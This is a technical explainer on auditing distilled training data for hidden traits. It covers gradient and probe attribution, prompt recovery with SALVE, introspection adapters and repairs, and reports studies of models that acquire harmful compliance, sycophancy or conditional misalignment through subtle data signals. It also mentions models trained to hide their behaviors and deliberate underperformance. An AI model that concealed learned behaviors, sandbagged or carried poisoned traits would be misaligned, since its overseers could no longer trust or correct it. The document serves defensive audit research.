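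| Long, garbled table | (6, −0.5) | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Plain summary of a lease | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0.18 | −0.50 |
| Answer that declines to joke | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −0.99 | −0.95 |

With a step size of 0.01, one step on the explanation of ice lowers the loss on the pun by about 0.022. The garbled table has the highest dot product, but only because its gradient is nearly three times as long. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) says TracIn is known to overestimate the influence of outliers with large gradients in this way. Cosine similarity ignores length and ranks the explanation of ice first. The last column assumes that the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so agreement on the first weight counts only a quarter as much. The explanation of ice also ranks first with this correction.

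TRAK, a method from 2023, makes a similar correction affordable for large models. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradient to a manageable list of numbers $\phi(z)$ while roughly preserving dot products. It then "whitens" these lists, which reduces the weight of directions that many training gradients share. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of all the training records, the core of the score is

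$$\phi(z')^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(z).$$

The full method also averages over several random matrices and saved models.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabelling 10% of the images in a training set, then ranking every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. But unlike mislabelled images, the tutor's puns are not outliers, because there may be thousands of them, all much alike.

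Near-copies are a particular problem for influence functions. Removing one pun may have no effect while a thousand similar ones remain, so each pun can score near zero even though together they caused the habit. TracIn avoids this because it credits each record with what it contributed during training. It requires checkpoints saved while the loss was falling quickly, since gradients are small late in training and the scores are less informative.

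### Adding up scores by generating prompt

If the company recorded which prompt produced each record, the auditor can test a whole prompt by adding up the scores of its records:

$$S(s) = \sum_{i:\, s_i = s} \text{TracIn}(z_i, z').$$

In the idealized version of TracIn, the scores of all records add up to the total fall in the loss on $z'$ during training, so $S(s)$ is the part of that fall that came from prompt $s$. Much of the fall would have nothing to do with puns, because training also teaches the student to write summaries. The auditor should therefore score the difference between the loss on the summary with the pun and the loss on the same summary with a plain ending.

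Suppose that training raised the log-probability of the pun, relative to the plain ending, by 4.0, and that the tutor prompt's records account for 3.0 of this. If they make up a tenth of the data, the average tutor record contributed

$$\frac{3.0/0.1}{1.0/0.9} = 27$$

times as much as the average record from any other prompt.

Averaging scores over many records can also reveal a cause that is too weak to see in any one record. Suppose a prompt raises the score of each of its records by 2% of the standard deviation of the noise. A ranking would barely separate those records from the rest, but the average over 100,000 of them would have a z-score of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 6.3$. Averaging reduces only random errors. If the tutor's records have unusually long gradients, the error has the same direction every time, and adding more records doesn't remove it.

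The auditor can check for such errors by comparing prompts within one kind of question and by repeating the calculation with gradient length in place of the score. Shuffling the prompt labels within each kind of question shows how large a sum chance would produce.

A sum of influence estimates can also be wrong because records interact. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a large group can change the weights a lot, while influence functions assume a small change. The paper's correction for interactions improved the estimates for linear models. A large sum is therefore a good reason to retrain without a prompt's records, though it doesn't reliably predict exactly how much the habit would weaken.

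### Scores from internal representations

Gradient methods can select training examples that resemble the query in wording rather than behavior. In Kowal, Paulo and colleagues' *Concept Influence* (2026), a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech laws, and an influence function linked this response to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. To avoid such matches, *Concept Influence* replaces the response with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil".

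The simplest methods of this kind use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction of the same sort as a steering vector, but here it measures a trait instead of adding one. If $a(x, y)$ is the model's activation for question $x$ and response $y$, the "projection difference" is

$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, \hat{y})\big],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the response that the student would give before training. A record scores highly if its response shows more of the trait than the student's own would. A still cheaper version, the vector filter, leaves out $\hat{y}$ and so can flag text that the student would have written anyway.

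Concept Influence combines the vector with the influence function. Let $f_v(x') = v \cdot a(x')$ be the strength of the trait in a test response $x'$. The score is

$$\nabla f_v(x')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta),$$

which estimates how training on $z$ changes the trait itself, instead of the probability of one particular text.

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on four datasets, in each of which half of the records were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to math problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, removed the highest-scoring records and retrained. Removal substantially reduced the "evil" trait on every dataset, and Concept Influence worked best. They also found that training on only the top 10–20% of records could make the model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave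 an evil score near 1 out of 100, and training on only the selected records gave a score about ten times as high.

The faster methods sometimes matched or beat Concept Influence. For sycophancy, projection difference worked best on two of the four datasets. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math errors, which don't resemble evil behavior. Scoring 1,000 records took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian.

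Fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on the full OpenAssistant dataset, a collection of conversations written by people, raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. When the vector filter kept only the safest 5% of the data, the evil score was 0.8 and the instruction-following score was still 67. This is encouraging, but a drop of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale is a small effect.

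The auditor could compute $v$ from the tutor prompt the same way as the cat vector, as long as the student shares the teacher's base model. Projection difference and the vector filter need only the untrained student, so the company could use them before training.

### A natural case: harmful requests with a word limit

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a behavior that nobody deliberately trained into OLMo 2 7B. The model learned it during direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but usually complied if the user added "no more than 50 words".

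Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful requests that showed the change. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the old model's refusal from those for the new model's harmful answer, then averaged the differences into a single vector, called a probe. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

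The top pairs contained offensive requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs cut it by 78%, but slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics. With 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a gradient method and a language-model judge, though both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Once the probe was built, scoring the whole dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

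The study also includes the closest published test to adding up scores by prompt. Twenty language models had written the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri calculated what percentage of each model's chosen responses were in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair involving any of the four models with the highest percentages. This cut the behavior by 84% but removed far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, it would have removed about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000 instead of 30,000. Each of the four ranking methods they tried also picked a different set of four models. An auditor who finds that one prompt has the highest score should therefore check whether a second method gives the same result before concluding that the prompt is responsible.

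### When gradient size does the work

OpenAI traced the goblin habit by comparing rewards, without using gradients. Nautiyal's *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines whether gradient methods could identify the responsible rollouts, and introduces a test suite called BehaviorTrace.

Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT". Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts earned a bonus reward if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should rank the rollouts that earned this bonus above all others.

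| Ranking method | Precision, seed 0 | Precision, seed 1 | Precision, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The scores in the first three rows are more than four times chance, but gradient size, which contains no information about "QZXBT", does as well or better on two of the three seeds. This is because the training method compares rollouts for the same prompt with each other, so a group whose rollouts all have the same reward produces no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, and therefore gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something, but within those steps they were all close to chance. They could hardly have done better in this test, because all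 the rollouts in a step shared one recorded gradient.

Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each rollout in a new set and tested whether cosine similarity could identify the rollouts containing "QZXBT". By then the model almost always wrote the word, so the average probability of a response's tokens predicted its presence at least as well as any gradient method. After correction for this, cosine similarity ranked a "QZXBT" rollout above another rollout from the same group 49%, 62% and 63% of the time on the three seeds, where chance is 50%. On a new set of rollouts from the second seed's model, the rate fell from 62% to 53%, which was not clearly above chance. A single run could therefore have supported either the conclusion that cosine similarity works or the conclusion that it doesn't.

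Gradients for individual tokens gave a more consistent result. The gradient for "QZXBT" in a rollout had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with the target gradient across all three seeds, as long as the target came from places where the model had actually used the word. With an artificial target, in which "QZXBT" opened the response, the cosines were near zero or negative. An auditor looking for the source of "goblin" should therefore score just that word where it occurs in real responses, because the other tokens in a long response can outweigh it. It is less clear how to do this for a tone or a way of arguing, which has no single token to score.

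### Habits with no small set of culprits

Attribution can also fail when no small group of records is responsible for the habit. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how OLMo 3 7B learned to abandon correct answers. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions it could answer, then challenged each answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

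Nothing in the preference data seems to teach the model to give in when a user corrects a fact. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved such a correction, and none of them showed the model giving in. Chosen responses agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that ranked highest under Xiao and Aranguri's method did not reduce the behavior.

Blank and colleagues also applied a selection method to half of the data, using a sycophantic system prompt. The same method had produced Spanish-speaking students from data without Spanish. With the model's usual training settings, students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs were no more sycophantic than students trained on a random 25,000. The amount of data mattered more. About 75,000 random pairs from this half were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset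 without changing the result.

Comparing the teachers still revealed the cause. In this half of the data, Qwen3-32B had written every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often. Swapping the two roles lowered the rate at which the student gave in to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in their students' rates. When no record stands out, an auditor should therefore compare the sources of the data, and the same reasoning applies to the prompts used to generate it.

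Ordinary fine-tuning data can be just as hard to filter. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained LoRA students of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, as ranked by probes, activations, EK-FAC or a language-model judge. Except for refusals, this rarely weakened a habit more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet students used the phrase just as often after the top 10% were removed.

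Rosser and Lee's methods worked when the cause was concentrated in some of the training examples. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which made 18.7% of the student's answers to other questions misaligned. They then removed 6,000 examples chosen by each method.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
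| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned most of the seven habits as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any chat data brings it out. Training on coding problems alone produced some degree of every habit except refusal. If this guess is right, an auditor could search the fine-tuning data for the source of a habit that came from an earlier stage of training. Testing the model as it was before fine-tuning would help catch this mistake, although such a model often doesn't behave like an assistant at all.

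### Why the auditor has to retrain

Attribution scores are predictions that only retraining can test. A method that finds more of the bad records may not reduce the behavior more. In Rosser and Lee's test, EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Removing random examples also weakened the behavior, so random removal is an essential comparison. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* adds that removing whole datasets overstates the influence of large ones, so the random set should be the same size as the suspected one.

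In an earlier setup similar to the main BehaviorTrace experiment, Nautiyal retrained without the boosted rollouts, and the rate of "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts didn't change the rate on any seed. This is much stronger causal evidence than any ranking in the study, though each rate comes from only 20 test prompts.

A positive result from retraining is easier to interpret than a negative one. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026) describes a student model, based on Gemini 3 Flash, that often doubted the year was 2026. It had learned from a Gemini teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, and 734 of the answers mentioned a date. Dropping those 734 examples had almost no effect on the doubts, but keeping the prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with those of other models removed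 the doubts. The researchers suggest that when the clearest examples are missing, milder ones elsewhere in the data still teach the behavior.

An auditor who only deleted those records would have wrongly cleared them. If the teacher is still available, it is better to use prompt ablation and train on the regenerated responses, which also keeps the mix of questions the same. A thorough test would have four arms: the original data, the data with the suspected records removed, the data with the same number of random records removed, and the data with regenerated responses. Four students per arm would require 16 training runs.

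Retraining accounts for most of the cost. Xiao and Aranguri spent about $30 scoring 378,000 pairs with a probe, whereas Rosser and Lee report that retraining took most of their time and money, even though they used LoRA and 1% of the original dataset. Smaller runs cost less but, like the small pilots described earlier, they can understate a diffuse habit such as OLMo's sycophancy.

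## Screening for signals that no reader can see

When an auditor doesn't know which trait to look for and nothing in the data gives a clue, word counts and attribution scores are of little use. The auditor can still use a model to test either the data before training or the student after training.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) argues that no single test will work for every hidden trait, because different parts of a network carry different traits. A part carries a trait if removing or replacing it stops the transfer but leaves the student's other behavior intact. In a toy network, the internal weights carried the trait, and a test before training worked. When language models learned to favor one word, the geometry of their output vocabulary carried the trait, and only a test after training was reliable. When they learned to agree with users'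 false claims, the internal weights were again the main carrier, but no test worked.

### A score based on the first training step

Madl's toy teacher is a small network that learns to classify handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in this training. A student with the same starting weights trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs when both receive random noise as input. The student classifies digits well above chance afterwards, even though it never receives an image of a digit during training.

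Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's internal weights as it learned the digits, and let $d_0$ be the direction of the student's first training step on the noise. The coverage score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d_0 \cdot \Delta}{\lVert d_0 \rVert \, \lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

Coverage measures how closely the student's first training step on the data would follow the direction the teacher moved. Cloud and colleagues' theorem guarantees that this step doesn't take the student away from the teacher, but it doesn't guarantee that the student moves far towards the teacher. An auditor can calculate coverage without training a student.

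Madl tried 54 kinds of noise and counted the trait as transferred if the student classified more than 30% of digits correctly. Coverage separated cases with transfer from cases without it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with transfer has higher coverage than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The length of the first step predicted accuracy no better than assuming the average accuracy every time.

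Madl wrongly expected noise made of fine detail to transfer little, because digits are smooth shapes. The student reached an accuracy of 82.5%, close to the 81.5% that the method predicted from a coverage of only 0.056.

This score has the same limitation as the theorem when used to audit the prompts that generated the data. Prompting a teacher doesn't change its weights, so $\Delta$ is zero and coverage is undefined. An auditor could first train the prompt's effects into a copy of the teacher and use that copy's weight change, but Madl's teachers acquired their traits through fine-tuning rather than a prompt.

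### Why deleting a word can leave the preference in place

Madl next fine-tuned teacher models to favor a single word, such as "seven". Students learned to match the teacher's next-word probabilities on strings of random tokens, with "seven" left out of the loss. On neutral prompts, the probability that a Pythia-410M student would write "seven" still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%.

The cause is the token entanglement described earlier. The model computes an internal vector $h$, and the score of a word $w$ is $W_w \cdot h$, where $W_w$ is that word's row in the output matrix. Related words often have similar rows. Suppose a model has two dimensions, with (1, 0) as the row for "eight" and (0.9, 0.3) as the row for "seven". If training moves $h$ by (2, 0) to raise the score of "eight" by 2, the score of "seven" rises by 1.8. That makes "seven" about six times as likely relative to words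 whose scores haven't changed, although it was never a training target.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Madl also left the 100 nearest neighbors of "seven" out of the loss, the student's probability of "seven" fell from 49% to 3%. Leaving out 100 random words of similar frequency instead had no effect. In the second experiment, Madl used no teacher that favored "seven" and only raised the probabilities of its neighbors. The student still acquired a preference for "seven", but a weaker one.

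Deleting a sensitive word from the training targets is a poor safeguard. In a test with ten brand names, the deleted name still reached an average probability of 40%. Madl also applied a public blocklist of 403 offensive terms and tested five of them. All five became at least a thousand times more likely.

Neighboring words matter less in number sequences like those of the owl experiment. A preference for a particular digit rose only from 0.015% to 1.7% there, and Madl accepts that something else may transmit most of a preference in such data. This fits Schrodi and colleagues' finding that preferences transfer even without entangled tokens.

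Coverage failed as a test for favored words. Its AUROC was 0.49 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, no better than guessing. It was 0.94 in Pythia-1B, but coverage didn't cause the preference to transfer. When Madl used a student from a separately trained Pythia model, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07 and the preference transferred just as strongly. An auditor who treated low coverage as a sign of safety would have approved this data. Separately trained models tend to develop similar neighbors for the same word, so a student doesn't need the teacher's starting weights to pick up the preference.

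### Scanning the finished student

A preference for one word is much easier to find after training, because the student gives that word an unusually high probability. Madl's scan measures the student's probability for every word on neutral prompts, compares it with that of control students, and flags the words with the largest increases.

Because the scan tests many words, it compares the student's largest rise with the largest rise in each control student. With 30 controls, a threshold set for 5% false alarms gave 6.7%. The AUROC was 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen. The favored word ranked in the top five in all 32 students tested for this. The scan worked even when the word's probability had reached only about 0.03%.

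Madl released distill-lint, a tool that applies this method. It needs the student and the base model it was trained from, but not the teacher, the generating prompt or a suspected word. It also tests whether a flagged word depends on its neighbors, and can edit the word's row to remove that dependence. Without control students, the tool can't estimate its false alarm rate, and Madl treats a result from a single student and its base as triage.

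A flagged word isn't necessarily an artifact. When Madl compared OLMo 2 1B Instruct with its base model, the words that had risen most included "always", "often", "generally" and "avoid". These are ordinary effects of training a model to be a careful assistant.

A clean scan means only that no single word has become unusually likely on the prompts tested. The scan could miss the cheerful tutor's puns, since each one uses different words. It could also miss a preference that appears only with the student's training prompt.

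### Behavior that depends on the situation

Behaviors that appear only in certain situations remain an unsolved case. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. To distinguish this from a general habit of saying yes, Madl measured how much more the model's agreement rose for false claims than for true ones. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect even when the loss excluded the words that directly express agreement.

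None of the audits Madl tried reliably identified this behavior in either of two model families. Coverage was slightly positive but varied too little to separate safe from unsafe data. The scan of the finished student detected something unusual, but no single word accounted for the behavior.

An auditor who suspects the behavior can still detect it by giving the student false claims and counting how often it agrees, which is essentially how Madl measured the effect. It is harder to find a conditional behavior that nobody has thought to test. The training questions contained factual claims, so the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy would pass equally well through lists of numbers.

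### Recovering the teacher's steering vector

Other researchers have looked for the trait by measuring how a model responds to the data. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used steering vectors to bias teachers towards different animals and had the teachers write numbers. They then gave the numbers to the original model and averaged the gradients of its loss with respect to its activations. These gradients show which changes in the activations would make the numbers more or less likely.

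In Gemma 2B, the average gradient for each dataset tended to align with the steering vector for the right animal. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations on the numbers showed no sign of the animal, so an auditor who recorded only activations would have missed it.

The gradient method has two serious limitations. It failed completely in both models when a system prompt, instead of a steering vector, had biased the teacher. The auditor also needs a list of candidate traits with a vector for each. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably couldn't have identified the animals without already having the right vectors. An earlier method, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes as probing with a dataset's average representations, has a similar restriction. According to *Subliminal Steering*, the auditor must know the general topic,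 such as favorite animals, to use that method.

*Subliminal Steering* describes a way to recover the vector without a list of candidates. The researchers froze the original model and trained a single vector, added at a range of layers, to make the model reproduce the steered teacher's numbers. To interpret the vector, they added it at increasing strengths while the model answered neutral questions such as "Who are you?" GPT-4o then described the pattern in the answers.

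The numbers contained information as specific as a single sentence. One teacher's steering vector promoted the sentence "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", and a Qwen model repeated it when the researchers added the vector recovered from the teacher's numbers. With DeepSeek-7B, the method identified 15 of 17 traits, where a trait counted as identified if a judge model's scores averaged above 2 out of 3. The weakest result was for a general sense of doom, which is harder to express as one phrase.

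The method's failure with prompted teachers is surprising given Blank and colleagues' evidence for a single direction. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that a prompt changes activations and attention throughout the model, so one vector may be too crude a copy of the prompt's effects. The studies also used different models and constructed their vectors differently.

### Turning the data back into a prompt

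The most promising method for auditing the prompts that generated the data is SALVE, from Hu and colleagues, which searches for a prompt instead of a vector. Like the comparison of candidate prompts described earlier, it looks for the prompt that makes the stored responses most likely, but it needs no list of candidates.

SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, and adjusts them until the model predicts the data well. Nobody can read these vectors, so SALVE queries the model for its system prompt and collects the responses. It builds a readable prompt one sentence at a time. In each round, it tries 64 possible continuations, measures how well the model predicts 256 training examples with each resulting prompt, and keeps the best four.

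Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in average loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's actual prompt. An older method that also has the model describe a soft prompt succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while seven other search methods never named the animal.

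Real datasets mix text from many sources, so the researchers also diluted the data with numbers from an unbiased teacher. SALVE began to miss the animal at about the dilution where students stopped acquiring the preference. In undiluted data, it could find a trait that students had not acquired under the usual training recipe. An auditor should therefore treat a recovered trait as a warning about the data, and train a student to check whether it acquires the trait.

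The method can also work when the searching model differs from the one that shaped the data. Hu and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B with a sycophantic or malicious system prompt to select 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000 existing ones. They then ran SALVE with five models, four of them unrelated to OLMo 2 1B. With almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another language model could guess the hidden trait. When run on randomly selected pairs, SALVE produced generic prompts.

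Recovered prompts can contain invented details. One prompt recovered from sycophantic data included a warning that the assistant was "very judgmental about carbs". An auditor can run the search several times and look for what the results have in common. SALVE was also much less reliable when a steering vector had biased the teacher, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs.

All these datasets were built to contain a hidden effect. In ordinary data, visible features could dominate the recovered prompt. If the cheerful tutor also had a hidden preference, for example, SALVE might recover only "explain science cheerfully", because that predicts far more of the text. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing the data and finding a separate prompt for each part. A company that recorded which prompt generated each response could use those records to divide the data.

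### Asking the student what it has learned

An auditor can also ask the finished student about its habits, but models often describe themselves poorly. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to improve these descriptions. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks. For most copies, the original model generated the training data after being instructed in its system prompt to show the behavior. They then trained one LoRA adapter to make every copy describe its own behavior. An auditor can attach this adapter to any new student with the same base model and ask the student whether it does anything unusual.

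Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to admit them. An investigating agent, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. On its own, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

Another test used nine models that had been fine-tuned, partly on encrypted text, to answer harmful requests. Someone reading the data might not have noticed anything wrong. The adapter's answers led to the right conclusion at least once for seven of the nine models. None of the test sets included preferences learned from number sequences, so the adapter's performance on those is unknown.

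The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. For models with no behavior like those in its training, it often reported one of those behaviors anyway. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from models that did underperform on purpose and in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. A single report is therefore weak evidence. The auditor should ask many times and compare the rate of such reports with the rate for control students.

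### What each method needs

None of these methods needs the generating prompt, and most don't need the teacher model. They differ more in how well they work when the teacher's trait came from a prompt.

| Method | When | Teacher needed | Suspected trait needed | Performance with prompted teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Before training | Yes, including its weight change | No | Undefined, because the weights don't change |
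| Comparing gradients | Before training | No | Yes, with a vector for each candidate | Failed |
| Recovering a steering vector | Before training | No | No | Failed in preliminary tests |
| SALVE | Before training | No | No | Named the animal in 18 of 20 runs |
| distill-lint | After training | No | No | Unknown, since Madl's teachers were fine-tuned |
| Introspection adapter | After training | No | No | Works on many students of prompted models |

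Recovering a vector requires the teacher's base model, and SALVE also needed it in the number experiments. The introspection adapter takes little compute to run once built, but building one for a new base model requires fine-tuning many copies of that model first.

SALVE is the best starting point for a company that has the data but has lost the prompt. It is also the only method in the table that has found a prompted trait before anyone trained a student.

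### Testing the version that users get

Companies often compress a model's weights before release by storing each one in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This process, called quantization, saves memory but introduces rounding errors. Masud and Shefa reported in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (November 2026) that quantization can greatly change the strength of a hidden preference.

In one experiment, two Qwen2.5-7B students were trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred pandas, and two controls were trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Two more students were trained on text that openly mentioned pandas, until their preference was about as strong as the first pair's. Each student was then tested for how likely it was to name the panda as its favorite animal.

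| Weights | Controls | Students of hidden data | Students of open data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17% | 53–56% | 51% |
| 8 bits (HQQ) | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| 4 bits (HQQ) | 17% | 61–67% | 50–52% |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 18% | 28–30% | 51–53% |

The arrangement of rounding errors from compression affected the hidden preference more than their size did. Two common compression methods, HQQ and NF4, produced errors of almost the same size, but one method strengthened the preference and the other removed most of it. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among neighboring weights, the preference ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength, after they subtracted the controls.

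Looking inside the model would not have revealed the difference, because both compression methods preserved more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, measured along its original direction. An auditor should therefore prompt the exact version the company will release, and compress the control students the same way.

The study covers one model, one animal and two training runs per condition. The open-data students trained for only 9 steps, compared with 342 for the others, so their stability may be due to a smaller weight change rather than the kind of data. But the results for the hidden preference still show that a 16-bit test can mislead in either direction.

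Numerical precision during training can also affect which traits a student acquires. When Madl stored the weights in a 16-bit format throughout training instead of a 32-bit one, the average probability of the favored word fell from 51% to 4% in Pythia and from 79% to 16% in Qwen, while sycophancy barely changed. A pilot student trained at lower precision to save money could therefore fail to acquire a word preference that the full-precision student would acquire.

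## Removing an artifact and preventing the next one

Suppose retraining has confirmed that the tutor prompt's joke instruction put puns into the student's lease summaries. The company can change the data, the rewards, the student's weights or the instructions the student receives when deployed. Cleaning the data or removing a reward has no effect until the company trains again.

| Repair | Main cost | What it can leave behind |
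|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged examples | Legitimate uses, and whatever else the examples taught | The persona's unflagged examples |
| Rewrite them with another model | One model call per example | Old habits of structure, and new ones from the rewriter |
| Regenerate them under a neutral prompt | Access to the teacher, and the prompt's wanted effects | The teacher's own habits |
| Remove the reward | The style it was meant to encourage | Saved rollouts from earlier training |
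| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | The most computing power | Anything still in the data or the checkpoint |
| Fine-tune the affected student on clean data | Much less computing power | The habit in contexts that resemble the original training |
| Add a suppressing instruction in use | Space in every conversation | The habit itself, wherever the instruction is missing |

### Deleting and rewriting examples

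A word filter can't tell a tic from a legitimate use. Deleting every response that contains "goblin" also deletes the fantasy stories. A gentler filter lowers the word to its normal rate within each kind of question. If a share $q$ of responses contain the word and the plain teacher's share is $p$, the company should keep this fraction of them:

$$k = \frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

If "goblin" appears in 5% of coding answers and the normal rate is 0.1%, the company keeps about 2% of the coding answers that contain the word. If it appears in 4% of stories and that is the normal rate, the company keeps all the stories that contain it.

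Word filters also miss most of a persona's output. The persona in the earlier example used "shenanigans" in 5% of its responses, so deleting those responses leaves the other 95% in the data, along with the persona's other mannerisms.

Deleting everything the persona wrote avoids this problem, but the student loses what those responses taught. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) measured this loss with six training sets. In each, 95% of the responses combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French written in capital letters, and 5% showed only the wanted trait. Models trained on the clean 5% alone showed much less of the wanted trait than models trained on a full-sized clean set. Training longer on the clean 5% recovered some of the trait, but in some of the six cases many responses then failed a validity check.

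Rewriting keeps the content of each example but introduces the rewriting model's own word patterns. Suppose the rewriter uses "crucial" in 3% of responses and the original teacher uses it in 1%. Rewriting the whole dataset raises the word's rate from 1% to 3%, while rewriting only the tenth of the data that came from the tutor raises it to 1.2%.

The rewriter's instructions also matter because they act as a second generating prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) deliberately put a trait into data by instructing Qwen3-32B to rephrase ordinary chat responses to make them egregiously misaligned. The rewritten responses were good enough to train on. Neither filtering nor paraphrasing reliably removes every hidden signal.

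### Regenerating the responses

If the teacher is still available, regenerating the data is usually the better repair. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on math solutions from teachers whose system prompts gave them a favorite animal, and trained controls on solutions from the same teachers without that prompt. They filtered out wrong answers and mentions of the animal.

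Averaged over training, the animal data raised the students' probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points, while the neutral data lowered it by 0.2. The neutral data improved mathematics accuracy at least as much, by 25.2 points compared with 23.0 for the animal data.

The animal prompt, however, had no useful effect that a neutral prompt would remove. In the tutor's case, a fully neutral prompt would remove the step-by-step explanations along with the jokes, so the company should cut only the joke instruction.

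### Repairing the student itself

Removing a reward changes what later training encourages, but fine-tuning on responses saved under the old reward can bring the habit back. The company therefore has to remove the reward, clean the saved responses, and retrain from a checkpoint that predates the habit.

Further fine-tuning on clean data is much cheaper, but it can hide a habit from ordinary tests without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o models that gave harmful answers to general questions after training on insecure code, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary helpful responses. The harmful answers almost vanished, but when a system prompt asked for answers in a Python template, 0.41% were still harmful, about ten times the rate without the template.

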